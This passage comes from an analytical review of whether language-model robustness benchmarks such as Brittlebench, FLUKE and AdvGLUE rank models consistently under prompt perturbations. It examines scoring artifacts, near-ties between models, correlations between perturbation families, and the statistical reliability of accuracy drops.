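This can't be the whole story, since the lowest values in Brittlebench imply more than swaps between neighbours. The gaps between the models matter too, as they did on AMEGA. Averaging each model's zero-shot accuracy over Brittlebench's six multiple-choice benchmarks gives this order:

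| Model | Average accuracy, original text |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 |

Nine of the 15 perturbations leave this order unchanged, including newlines, which caused the most reordering on individual tasks. The other six each swap one pair of adjacent models. Four of them swap the two 70B Llama models, which are the closest in accuracy in the table. No perturbation closes the 9-point gap below Qwen3-4B or the 21-point gap above Llama 3.1 8B.

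Romanou and colleagues also tested two commercial models but excluded them from their count of changed rankings. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 78.6%, and GPT-5, at its minimum reasoning setting, averaged 74.0%. Including both reduces the number of perturbations that leave the order unchanged from nine of 15 to two. GPT-5 contributes little to this drop, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 scores 0.1 points above Qwen3-8B on the original text and falls below it in five of the seven newly changed rankings. Adding one model that nearly ties with another therefore made the same perturbations look far more disruptive.

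*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, shows the same effect of crowding. Changing the prompt moved individual models by up to seven places out of 15 in the ranking by overall score. But a typical model's score varied by only 0.034, while the gap between the best and worst models was 0.242, and the strong models scored clearly higher than the weak ones with every version of the prompt.

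Crowding also helps to explain the low tau that Alzahrani and colleagues found after shuffling the options. Their 11 models scored between 24% and 45% on the shuffled questions, where guessing gives 25%, and a one-point difference came to three questions. Almost any of these suites would keep a model that scores 85% on the original benchmark ahead of one that scores 60%, but the order of two models a point apart could easily depend on the suite.

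However, some reversals involve models that were far apart, so near-ties cannot explain every reversal. With worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-8B lost 27 points when quotation marks were added at both ends, and it fell from second to fourth in the averaged Brittlebench ranking. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B led Llama 3.3 70B by 65% to 54% on the original text but trailed by 20% to 49% after padding.

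### Correct answers that the scoring misses

A model can give the right answer in a form that the scoring program fails to recognise. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from such scoring errors. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, each with 12 prompt templates, and scored the results in two ways. The conventional method for multiple-choice questions takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. In the alternative, the model replies freely and a second language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judges whether the reply matches the correct answer.

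The templates differ in ways that directly affect conventional scoring. Some label the options A to D and others 1 to 4. Some specify a reply such as "I have chosen option [choice]", and others end with "Response:". A model that would answer in a full sentence may assign little probability to a bare letter, even if the sentence would have named the correct option. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma-2 9B under conventional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with half a point when the judge was used.

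The rankings also became more stable. The table shows the mean rho between pairs of templates. Conventional scoring covered only the four open models on these benchmarks, so only the first two columns of figures can be compared fairly.

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring, four models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
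| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Hua and colleagues emphasise the improvement on ARC-Challenge, which is the largest of the three. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the order of the four models still changed a great deal even when the judge scored the answers.

The last column looks better mostly because it includes three commercial models. With four models, rho is 1 − Σd²/10, so a value of 0.50 means Σd² is about 5. With seven models, rho is 1 − Σd²/56. If the three commercial models always take the top places in the same order, the same rank changes among the other four give 1 − 5/56, or 0.91, close to the reported 0.90. Adding models that are easy to tell apart can therefore make a ranking look stable even if models with similar accuracy are as hard to order as before.

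Three human annotators marked 3,600 answers, and their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). Using GPT-4o mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge hardly changed the results. But a judge may introduce a new source of instability while removing another. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording the judging prompt changed model rankings on a test of factual correctness so much that tau was only 0.18.

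A judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the conventional rules simplify mathematical expressions and check whether they are equivalent. Rho was 0.96 with either these rules or the judge. This is good evidence that carefully written rules can be enough, but the prompt changes were also milder on MATH, mainly different labels, such as "Problem:" or "Task:", and different worked examples.

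The strength of this objection depends on whether a perturbation changes the form of the reply. Hua and colleagues varied instructions and option labels, but did not test typos, synonyms or dropped words. Their account fits the results of Mizrahi and colleagues fairly well. In one of those examples, replacing the full stop at the end of an instruction with a colon raised a model's accuracy from 4% to 65%, and the colon probably didn't teach the model anything about the task. Rankings also agreed better on BIG-bench Hard, where every prompt included an example of the expected reply format, than on LMENTRY. But BIG-bench Hard also had different tasks and used only 11 of the 16 models, so the format examples may not explain the better agreement.

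Rigid scoring explains much less about paraphrased questions. Lunardi and colleagues also scored answers rigidly, taking the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) as the model's answer, yet their rankings were stable. They never changed the instruction or the option numbers, so any failure to recognise a model's answers would have affected the original and paraphrased questions alike. In such a design, rigid scoring lowers a model's score but does not by itself change the ranking.

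Brittlebench probably lies between these cases. For its multiple-choice questions, Romanou and colleagues counted only answers that a model placed inside an answer tag. In the few-shot setting, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 11% with quotation marks at both ends, 13% with newlines and 16% with an added persona. All three figures are well below chance, so many of its replies must have contained no answer that the program could read. These failures can't have changed the averaged ranking, since the model was already last. If the same thing happened to Qwen3-8B, it would explain why a few quotation marks dropped it below a smaller model from the same family. Romanou and colleagues attribute Qwen3-32B's losses in the GSM8K reversal to unstable reasoning, but the program may have missed correct answers there too, which would lower accuracy just as wrong answers do.

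Typos are a cleaner test than padding because they do not change the requested reply format, although a model could still misread a badly misspelt instruction. The zero-shot rho of 0.82 for typos is harder to dismiss than the values for padding, but it is also closer to what a few swaps between similar models would produce.

Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers so that a program can compare texts by meaning. Unlike chat models, they produce no reply for a scorer to misread, so missed answers cannot explain changes in their ranking. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) rewrote test texts in several ways, including expansion, summary and changes of style. The mean tau with the original rankings was only 0.555 on English datasets, compared with 0.761 on multilingual ones. Rankings from repeats of the same transformation agreed better with one another than with the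 original, so chance variation in the rewriting was not the main cause. However, expanding or summarising a text is a larger change than adding a typo, and closely matched models would lower tau here too.

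## Whether models that resist one kind of change also resist others

Of the eight models in Brittlebench, GPT-5 lost the least accuracy when stray characters were added to the prompt and the most when GPT-4o paraphrased the question. Ranking models by how much accuracy they lose is more likely to reveal such a contrast than ranking them by accuracy on altered text, which mostly follows their ranking on unaltered text.

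No published study appears to have run two or more of TextFlint, CheckList, AdvGLUE, HELM and PromptRobust on the same models and correlated the rankings of models by how much their scores drop. Researchers who compare suites usually compare their contents. Romanou and colleagues, for instance, list which perturbations and analyses Brittlebench and eleven earlier works include, but not how the same models score on them. The available evidence comes from comparing families of perturbation within one suite, and from a few studies that ran the same models on several tests.

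### Four families in Brittlebench

Brittlebench has the best published figures for comparing how well models resist different kinds of change. The table shows each model's drop in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks with no worked examples in the prompt. Each family contains three to six perturbations, and the table gives the drop for the one that hurt that model most. Ranks are in brackets, with 1 for the smallest drop.

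| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 (1) | 1.87 (2) | 1.56 (4) | 0.38 (3) |
| GPT-5 | 9.32 (7) | 0.77 (1) | 4.75 (6) | 5.66 (8) |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.54 (4) | 5.41 (3) | 0.83 (2) | 0.49 (4) |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.50 (5) | 16.47 (7) | 0.95 (3) | 0.60 (5) |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.27 (6) | 7.17 (5) | 0.79 (1) | 1.18 (7) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 (3) | 6.65 (4) | 1.88 (5) | 0.88 (6) |
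| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 (2) | 10.51 (6) | 5.31 (7) | −0.01 (1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 (8) | 21.61 (8) | 14.78 (8) | 0.00 (2) |

The two Llama 3.1 models did better on all three kinds of paraphrase than on the original questions, but the published table lists these gains as drops of about zero.

Romanou and colleagues give enough figures to correlate the four rankings, but do not report the correlations. For word-level changes and padding, Σd² is 60, so rho is 1 − 360/504, or 0.29. The next table gives rho for every pair of families, calculated in four ways from the published results. The first column uses the drops above, and the second uses the same drops without GPT-5. For each family, the third uses a model's average drop and the fourth its lowest accuracy.

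| Pair of families | Largest drop | Largest drop, without GPT-5 | Average drop | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level and padding | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Word-level and added context | 0.14 | −0.11 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Word-level and paraphrase | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Padding and added context | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Padding and paraphrase | −0.48 | −0.21 | −0.62 | 0.86 |
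| Added context and paraphrase | −0.45 | −0.71 | −0.19 | 0.95 |
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.90 |

How much accuracy a model loses to one family of changes is, on average, almost unrelated to how much it loses to another. The mean correlation between rankings by accuracy drop is 0.02, and dividing each drop by clean accuracy raises it only to 0.10. Ranking the same models by their accuracy on the changed text raises it to 0.90. The models' clean accuracies span 38 points, whereas their largest word-level drops all lie within 3 points of each other, so the drops can rarely change the order by accuracy.

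The individual correlations are much less reliable than the contrast between drop and accuracy. With eight models, a rho of 0.29 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8, and none of the six values in the first column is far enough from zero to rule out chance. GPT-5 alone accounts for 36 of the 60 in the sum of squared rank differences between word-level changes and padding, so leaving it out raises that correlation to 0.68.

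GPT-5's results also look odd because it lost at least 3.5 points under all twelve perturbations outside the padding family. These include adding spaces around punctuation, which lowered no other model's accuracy by more than 1.1 points. Such uniform losses may partly reflect differences between test runs rather than a separate weakness to each kind of change. GPT-5's drops also varied widely between benchmarks. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for its drop ran from 0 to 10.9 points for padding and from 0.7 to 12.4 for paraphrase. The contrast at the start of this section could therefore shrink or disappear with other benchmarks.

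Comparing models by their worst result in each family is also a problem because the worst perturbation differs between models. GPT-5's largest word-level drop came from typos, while Claude Opus 4.5's came from runs of extra spaces between characters. Qwen3-8B's 16-point drop under padding came entirely from quotation marks, and padding with spaces didn't lower its score. Using average drops instead raises the correlation between word-level changes and added context from 0.14 to 0.93. Typos sharply lowered the Qwen models' scores, but most other word-level changes barely affected them, so averaging raises their word-level rank to about their rank on added context.

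The choice of benchmarks matters about as much. Romanou and colleagues also report drops on three of the six benchmarks (MMLU, TruthfulQA and GPQA), with three more models. For the original eight models, the correlation between drops from word-level changes and drops from padding falls from 0.29 on all six benchmarks to −0.55 on these three. With all eleven models it is −0.67. Mistral 8B lost the least to word-level changes (2.8 points) and the most to padding (17.7), while GPT-5 lost the most to word-level changes (12.2) and the least to padding (0.1). Most of the models that lost the least to word-level changes are small, perhaps because they had fewer correct answers to lose.

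The low correlations might show only that the drops are noisy, if every ranking by drop is this unstable. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues regard different types of perturbation as largely equivalent sources of noise, so they would expect two families to agree about as well as two measurements of the same family. Brittlebench allows a rough check because it ran every test on the six open-weight models both with and without worked examples. Between these two settings, rho for the same family is 0.49 for word-level changes, 0.77 for padding, 0.77 for added context and −0.26 for paraphrase, with a mean of 0.44. Between different families in the same setting, the mean rho is 0.03 without worked examples and −0.02 with them.

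Outside paraphrase, the rankings seem consistent within a family but not across families, though six models are too few to be sure. Most paraphrase drops were too small to rank. Padding and added context are the only pair that agrees in both settings, with a rho of 0.60 in each. That agreement may come from the scoring, since either change can make a model fail to put its answer in the required tag.

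### Two separate adversarial tests

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) came closer to comparing separate suites in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*. They tested ten models on five tasks from AdvGLUE and on the hardest of the three rounds of ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another. People wrote new items for each ANLI round, trying to fool the models then available, rather than altering existing questions.

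The paper calls its score the attack success rate, but it is evidently the share of wrong answers, because guessing scores 50% on tasks with two possible answers and 66.7% on tasks with three. The table gives the average score over the five AdvGLUE tasks and the score on ANLI.

| Model | AdvGLUE, % wrong | ANLI, % wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29.9 | 55.3 |
| text-davinci-002 | 42.0 | 68.8 |
| text-davinci-003 | 43.5 | 62.9 |
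| Flan-T5-L | 51.0 | 68.6 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 54.1 | 70.0 |
| OPT-66B | 54.5 | 58.3 |
| DeBERTa-L | 55.6 | 69.3 |
| BART-L | 57.3 | 57.7 |
| GPT-J-6B | 57.6 | 66.5 |
| BLOOM | 57.6 | 66.5 |
| Guessing | 53.3 | 66.7 |

ChatGPT comes first in both rankings, the result Wang and colleagues emphasise. The rankings of the other nine models have almost nothing in common, and rho for all ten is 0.07. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 falls from second to eighth, while BART-L rises from eighth to second.

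Rankings by accuracy usually agree well, but these don't because so many of the models could barely do the tasks, which makes their order mostly arbitrary. Six of the ten did worse than guessing on AdvGLUE, and six did no better than guessing on ANLI. GPT-J-6B and BLOOM have identical scores on all six tests, which suggests that both repeated the same answer for every question.

BART-L is a more meaningful case, since it beat guessing on ANLI by 9 points over 1,200 items. For tests of whether one statement follows from another, Wang and colleagues used a version of BART-L already trained on that task. BART-L also beat guessing by 8 points on MNLI, the AdvGLUE task most like ANLI, but did worse than guessing on the other four tasks. Comparing ANLI with MNLI alone raises rho from 0.07 to 0.33. Some of the disagreement between the two suites therefore comes from differences between their tasks,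 and would probably remain if nobody had altered any text.

### Passing one robustness test and failing another

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, used a wider range of tests on an older kind of model. They trained each of 19 models, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, separately for particular tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review or spotting duplicate questions. To choose the tests, they reviewed 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 and collected 101 pairings of a training set with a test set from a different source.

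Some of these test sets came from another source, such as reviews of a different kind of product. In 14 pairings of an ordinary test with one from another source, at least one model scored over 90% on the ordinary test and lost no more than 3 points on the other. By that standard, models solved the robustness problem in these pairings, and in some of them even a small model did.

Results were very different on challenge sets, which are questions that researchers design to expose a particular weakness. Among models that did well on the ordinary test of whether one statement follows from another, the best score was 97.9% on a challenge set called Breaking NLI, but only 49.6% on the hardest round of another, ANLI. A developer could therefore call a model for this task robust or fragile depending on which challenge set they used. Sentiment models, by contrast, passed their challenge sets.

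CheckList exposed failures that accuracy on the standard test did not show. All 19 models trained to spot duplicate questions scored above 89% on that test. Their accuracy on CheckList's 53 tests for this task varied far more, and was as low as 51% for the smallest OPT model. On seven of the tests, covering five abilities, no model got above 60%. Larger models generally did better overall, but on several tests accuracy fell by 10 points from one model size to the next larger one.

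Gupta and colleagues used a fourth kind of test, contrast sets, mainly on Flan-T5-11B, which is not one of the 19 models. A contrast set groups an original question with slightly edited versions that have different correct answers, and a model passes only if it gets the whole group right. Flan-T5 did far worse by this measure than on the original questions alone, partly because getting several questions right is harder than getting one right. Two more recent models, Llama 2 and Tülu 2, were on average less consistent across these groups than Flan-T5.

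Whether an individual model counts as robust clearly depends on the test. It is less clear whether the ranking of models does too, because Gupta and colleagues do not report correlations between tests. All 19 models could fail CheckList and pass a test on reviews from another source while keeping the same order on both. Contrast sets and many CheckList tests also measure more than resistance to perturbations. A contrast set tests whether a model's answer changes when a small edit changes the correct answer, so a model whose answers stayed the same after every small edit would do badly on it.

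### Rankings that depend on the task

Newer models show similar reversals across tasks when the kinds of change stay the same. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) applied up to 17 kinds of modification to six tasks, with about 100 altered items for each combination. The modifications range from misspellings and capitals to passive sentences, casual style and Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. GPT-4o wrote the altered versions, and people checked them. The score is the share of items on which a model's answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so lower is better.

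The table shows the average over all modifications for five large models on five of the tasks: labelling names in a text, identifying who a pronoun refers to, spotting contradictions in a dialogue, solving GSM8K's school mathematics problems, and following checkable instructions.

| Model | Names | Pronouns | Dialogue | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 12.7 | 8.3 | 2.9 | 10.8 |
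| Claude 3.5 | 6.7 | 9.7 | 7.1 | 2.7 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.4 | 10.7 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 13.0 | 10.5 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 12.3 |

Llama 3.1 is the most stable of the five models on names and dialogue and the least stable on mathematics. GPT-5 is the most stable on pronouns and mathematics and the least stable on dialogue. Across the ten pairs of tasks, rho ranges from −0.8 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.02. Only Claude 3.5 ranks in the top three on all five tasks, but on a sixth, judging the sentiment of film reviews, Otmakhova and colleagues found it unstable under many modifications that hardly affected the other large models.

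Some of these differences may come from randomness rather than the modifications. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 ran with random word choice switched on, while the other three models ran with it off. DeepSeek R1 scored at least 8% under every modification on the names task, and rerunning the unaltered text might have produced some of that. But randomness cannot explain the reversal between Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, which both ran without it. Llama 3.1 was steadier on dialogue, scoring 5.1% against Claude's 7.1%, but less steady on mathematics, where 71 of its 1,300 answers changed between right and wrong, compared with 35 of Claude's.

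The averages also include negation, which often changes the correct answer. Otmakhova and colleagues updated the answer key where it did, so those items don't measure resistance to harmless edits. On mathematics, negation accounts for a large part of every model's score, but leaving it out does not change the ranking of the five models.

FLUKE also allows comparisons between kinds of modification within a single task. These cover eight models, because BERT, GPT-2 and T5, which are much smaller and were trained on the specific task, were also run on four of the tests. On pronouns, the ranking by changes to spelling, capitals and punctuation correlates positively with the ranking by active-to-passive changes (rho = 0.67) but negatively with the ranking by replaced words, such as synonyms, idioms and invented words (rho = −0.74). Claude 3.5 had the best score of the eight on misspellings (2%)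 and the worst on replaced words (18%), where GPT-2, a model from 2019, scored 3%. On the names task, the rankings by spelling-type changes and by replaced words correlate positively (rho = 0.40). Whether two kinds of modification rank models similarly can therefore depend on the task, but these are only a few of many possible comparisons, and each score rests on about 100 items.

*FLUKE* also found some evidence of a more general kind of robustness when it compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 on mathematics. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters lowered the score for all 13 kinds of modification. The score fell from 10% to 2% for misspellings, from 12% to 1% for replaced words, and from 16% to 6% for casual style. If all models differed as much as these two, rankings by different families would agree well. Part of the improvement is automatic, since a model that solves nearly every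 problem has few borderline answers left to change. Going from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters brought no further general gain, and seven of the 13 scores got worse.

Kodavali and Singh (2026) report similarly mixed results in *LANTERN* for 12 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They added typos to as many as half the words in a question, doubled or removed letters, and changed the answer options, for instance by replacing a wrong option with "All of the above". On MMLU-Pro, Gemma-2-2B was among the models that handled all three kinds of spelling change best, and it did better with typos than on the original questions. But on GPQA it had the largest losses from changed options, about 12% with "All of the above" and 9.7% with options such as "Both A and B".

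Microsoft's Phi models showed nearly the opposite pattern. Typos lowered Phi-3.5-mini's MMLU score by 10.6%, the largest drop of any model, while the "Both A and B" change slightly raised both Phi models' scores on GPQA. Kodavali and Singh suggest that the Phi models are not used to noisy writing because they were trained on synthetic text, though they did not test this.

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the kind of change from the effect of the benchmark, because typos had no clear effect on GPQA for any model. Gemma-2-2B may also look more resistant on MMLU-Pro than it is, since a model that small probably had few correct answers to lose on such a hard test. An "All of the above" option is more than a surface change, because the model has to rule out a new claim about the other options.

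### Reversals from the score and the severity

In the studies above, the task or benchmark often changed along with the perturbation. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using the same 300 Wikipedia passages throughout. It compared four sizes of GPT-2 with two small Qwen2.5 models under six kinds of change: random characters, typos, random tokens, random words, synonyms and shuffled tokens. Most of these damage the meaning, so the study tests resistance to corruption more than to harmless rewording.

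One of the two scores is the rise in negative log-likelihood, which is higher when a model assigns less probability to the text it must predict. When 30% of the text was changed, GPT-2's negative log-likelihood rose less than Qwen2.5's under five of the six perturbations and more under the sixth, shuffling. The other score measures how much a model's own continuation of the passage changes. Qwen2.5's continuations changed less than GPT-2's under all six perturbations, although the differences for random tokens and synonyms were tiny.

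The ranking also depended on how much of the text was altered. At 5%, random characters and typos raised Qwen2.5's negative log-likelihood less than GPT-2's, but at 30% they raised it more. Chan and colleagues conclude that their results do not support a uniform ranking of the two model families.

The log-likelihood result needs some caution. Chan and colleagues point out that the two families tokenize text differently, so their per-token scores are not strictly comparable. A large rise is also not necessarily a fault, because if the altered words are among those the model has to predict, a good model of English should assign random words a very low probability.

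### Which kind of change does the most harm

Suites even differ in which kinds of change are hardest for models. In Brittlebench, all eight models' scores fell more with their worst word-level change than with their worst paraphrase. Ackerman and colleagues found that the accuracy of Llama3-Instruct (70B) fell more with paraphrases than with superficial edits on all three of their datasets. *FLUKE* also found that natural changes, such as a new sentence structure or style, were on average more disruptive than misspellings and stray capitals.

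Differences in typo severity probably explain much of this. By default, Brittlebench gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, while the misspellings in *FLUKE* are minimal edits such as one added or missing letter. The source of the paraphrases may also matter. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's rewordings may have made some questions easier by making their language more standard, which would fit the gains of the two Llama 3.1 models.

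This affects rankings because many suites combine their families into one score, which depends most on the families with the largest and most varied drops. GPT-5's four drops in the Brittlebench table average 5.1 points, which ranks it fifth of eight models. A suite with the same four families but milder typos and harsher paraphrases could easily rank it last.

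## How much disagreement sampling error can produce

Two suites can rank models differently by drop even if they measure the same thing. Each suite uses a limited set of questions, and another equally good set would give every model a slightly different score. These differences have little effect on rankings by accuracy, where most gaps between models are large, but they can easily reverse the order of models in a ranking by drop, where the gaps are small.

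### The standard error of a drop

The standard error of a score is roughly how far the score would typically move from one set of questions to another of the same size. For an accuracy C measured on n questions, it is √(C(1 − C)/n). A model that gets 75% of 1,000 questions right has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points.

A drop needs a different formula because the model answers each question in two versions. If a and b are again the shares of answers that change from right to wrong and from wrong to right, the standard error of the drop, a − b, is

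SE = √((a + b − (a − b)²)/n).

Suppose that perturbing the text changes 60 of 1,000 answers from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. Accuracy drops by 4.0 points, with a standard error of √((0.08 − 0.0016)/1000), or 0.9 points, and a 95% confidence interval from about 2.3 to 5.7 points. This calculation pairs each model answer on the clean text with its answer on the perturbed text. Treating the two versions as unrelated tests would give a standard error of 2.0 points for a model with 75% clean accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the paired calculation whenever it is practical.

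In this example, the drop has a smaller standard error (0.9 points) than the accuracy it comes from (1.4 points). But the reliability of a ranking depends on how large the error is relative to the differences between models. If models typically differ by 10 points in accuracy but only 1 point in drop, the ranking by drop is less reliable.

Randomness in a model's word choice adds to the error. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, point out that comparing one answer from before a change with one from after it cannot separate the effect of the change from this randomness. Random flips go in both directions, so on average they don't alter the measured drop, but they make it less precise. If another 40 answers in the example flipped from right to wrong and another 40 from wrong to right, the drop would still be 4.0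 points, but its standard error would rise to 1.3.

Averaging several answers to each question reduces the error due to randomness in the models' answers. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared pairs of models and separated this error from the error due to the choice of questions. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the standard error from randomness in the answers was typically more than twice that from the choice of questions.

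Random flips also inflate scores that count flips in either direction, because they add up instead of cancelling. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of benchmark questions. Each of their eight models answered every question 20 times with this padding and 20 times without it. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.5's chance of a correct answer appeared to change by an average of 4.6 points per question, up or down. Comparing random samples of its unpadded answers with one another gave an average difference of 2.2 points, so nearly half of the apparent change would have shown up without padding.

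### Reliability and the limit it sets on agreement

The reliability of a score is the share of the variance between models that is not sampling error:

R = (variance of true scores)/(variance of true scores + variance of errors).

A reliability of 1 means that another set of questions would reproduce the differences between models exactly, and 0 means that the differences are due entirely to chance. Reliability depends on the group of models as well as on the test. If the true drop in accuracy is the same for every model, the reliability of the measured drop is 0, however many questions the suite has. *Beyond classical metrics* notes that, for difference scores in general, a reliability near 0 does not show that the measurement is faulty.

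Subtraction tends to produce low reliability because it removes most of what distinguishes the models. Suppose that clean and perturbed accuracy vary equally across models, each with reliability r, and correlate at c. If their errors are independent, the reliability of the difference is

(r − c)/(1 − c).

With r = 0.99 and c = 0.98, the formula gives only 0.5. Robustness suites do somewhat better than this because both versions come from the same questions, so part of the error also cancels.

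Psychologists have the same difficulty with experiments that compare a person's performance in two conditions. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) explain in *The reliability paradox* why well-established effects often fail to distinguish reliably between individuals. An effect that is about the same size in everyone is easy to reproduce, but the real differences between people are then too small to rank them reliably. Synonym changes to benchmark questions have a similarly uniform effect, lowering nearly every model's accuracy by a few points.

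Low reliability weakens correlations. The rule, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores. It assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. Strictly, it applies to the ordinary correlation between scores, but it is a reasonable approximation for rho. Two suites that measure the same thing with a reliability of 0.5 each will correlate at only 0.5 on average. If their true correlation is 0.6, they will correlate at 0.3.

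Zhang and colleagues used this rule to check a result of their own. They wanted to know whether padding affects the same questions in different models, and on MMLU-Pro the mean correlation between models was 0.00. To find out whether noise could have hidden a relationship, they repeatedly split each model's answers to every question into two halves and correlated the changes measured in each half. The correlations averaged 0.73, which implied a reliability of at least 0.75 for every model's full set of answers. A true correlation of 0.30 would therefore still have appeared as at least 0.22, so sampling error does not explain the zero. (They were comparing questions within a benchmark, not ranking models, but the same check works for rankings.)

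### The error that two drops share

Sampling error can also make two suites seem to agree more than they do. If both alter the same questions, researchers usually subtract each perturbed accuracy from the same clean accuracy. A model that did unusually well on the original questions by chance will then seem to lose more accuracy than it really does on both suites.

When two suites alter the same questions, the errors in the two drops are correlated, because a question that the model originally got right can only flip to wrong, whichever suite alters it. Suppose each suite produces the 60 and 20 flips of the earlier example. If half of each kind fall on the same questions in both suites, the correlation is 0.49. If the flips fall independently among the questions the model originally got right and among those it got wrong, the correlation is only about 0.06. The first case is probably more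 realistic when the model can only just answer many of the questions.

With a correlation e between the errors, the attenuation rule becomes

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂) + e × √((1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)).

If two suites each have a reliability of 0.5 and e = 0.5, the second term is 0.25. The suites would then correlate at 0.25 if they measured unrelated things and at 0.75 if they measured the same thing. *Disentangling within- and between-subject correlations in cognitive models* reports simulations in which two difference scores with no true differences between individuals correlated at −0.71, only because their errors were related.

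Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested whether padding has larger effects on questions where a model's answers are already uncertain. The correlation between uncertainty and the padding effect was 0.66 when they used the same unpadded answers to calculate both, but fell to 0.21 when they used separate answers for each.

Brittlebench calculates the drop for all four families from the same clean accuracy, so error in that accuracy would tend to raise the correlations between their drops. This shared error therefore cannot explain why the rankings by drop agree so poorly, although low reliability could.

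### An approximate calculation for SQuAD and MMLU

*Same Meaning, Different Scores*, which tested 23 models on synonym changes, does not report the reliability of its score drops, but its published figures allow a rough estimate. On 1,000 SQuAD questions scored by exact match, the average drop is 4.2 points, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points across the 23 models.

The standard errors have to be inferred from the asterisks that mark significant drops. These are based on McNemar's test, which in effect divides each drop by its standard error. Qwen3-235B's drop of 2.1 points was not significant at the 5% level, so its standard error must be about 1 point or more. GPT-5-Nano's drop of 3.5 points was significant at the 0.1% level, so its standard error must be no more than about 1.1 points. For gemini-2.5-flash, the standard error is between 0.9 and 1.1 points.

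If a standard error of 0.9 is typical of all 23 models, sampling error accounts for 0.81 of the total variance of 1.21, so about a third of the variance between the models' drops is real. That share falls to a sixth if the standard error is 1.0, and to zero if it is 1.1.

Even that third depends heavily on one model, gemma-3-270m, which answered 21% of the original questions correctly and lost only 0.9 points. Without it, the standard deviation is 0.86, no more than sampling error alone would produce. Clean accuracy on the same questions is far more reliable, at about 0.99 for all 23 models and 0.97 without gemma-3-270m.

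This calculation could be wrong in either direction. It treats the models' errors as independent, although all the models answered the same questions. If the sample contained many questions that synonyms make harder for every model, all the drops would be larger, but the ranking would stay the same. With a correlation of 0.3 between models' errors, the real share of the variance could be about half. But *Adding Error Bars to Evals* points out that SQuAD questions come in related groups, and McNemar's test ignores this. If the sample contains many questions about the same passages, the true standard errors are probably larger than the asterisks imply.

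MMLU has almost 16 times as many questions, and its drops are much more reliable. Among the 20 models with clean accuracy above 50%, the synonym drops have a standard deviation of 1.08 points, about the same as on SQuAD. But their standard error is only about 0.3 to 0.4 points, so their reliability is roughly 0.86 to 0.92.

The synonym drops of these 20 models on MMLU and SQuAD correlate at about 0.01, but the published SQuAD drops are too imprecise to show whether resistance to synonyms on one benchmark is related to resistance on the other. With reliabilities of 0.9 for MMLU and one third for SQuAD, the correlation would be only about 0.55 even if the two benchmarks measured the same thing. A true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.33, which is not significantly different from zero with 20 models.

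### Checks before concluding that suites disagree

Researchers with question-level results can measure a suite's reliability directly by randomly splitting its questions into two halves, ranking the models on each half, and correlating the rankings. The original and altered versions of a question should all stay in the same half. Unlike the SQuAD calculation, this check needs no assumption about whether the models' errors are independent, because an error that shifts every model's drop equally does not affect the correlation.

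Each half has fewer questions than the whole suite, so its ranking is less reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for length. If a test has reliability R, a similar test with k times as many questions has reliability

kR/(1 + (k − 1)R).

For two halves that correlate at 0.33, k = 2 gives a reliability of 0.5 for the whole suite.

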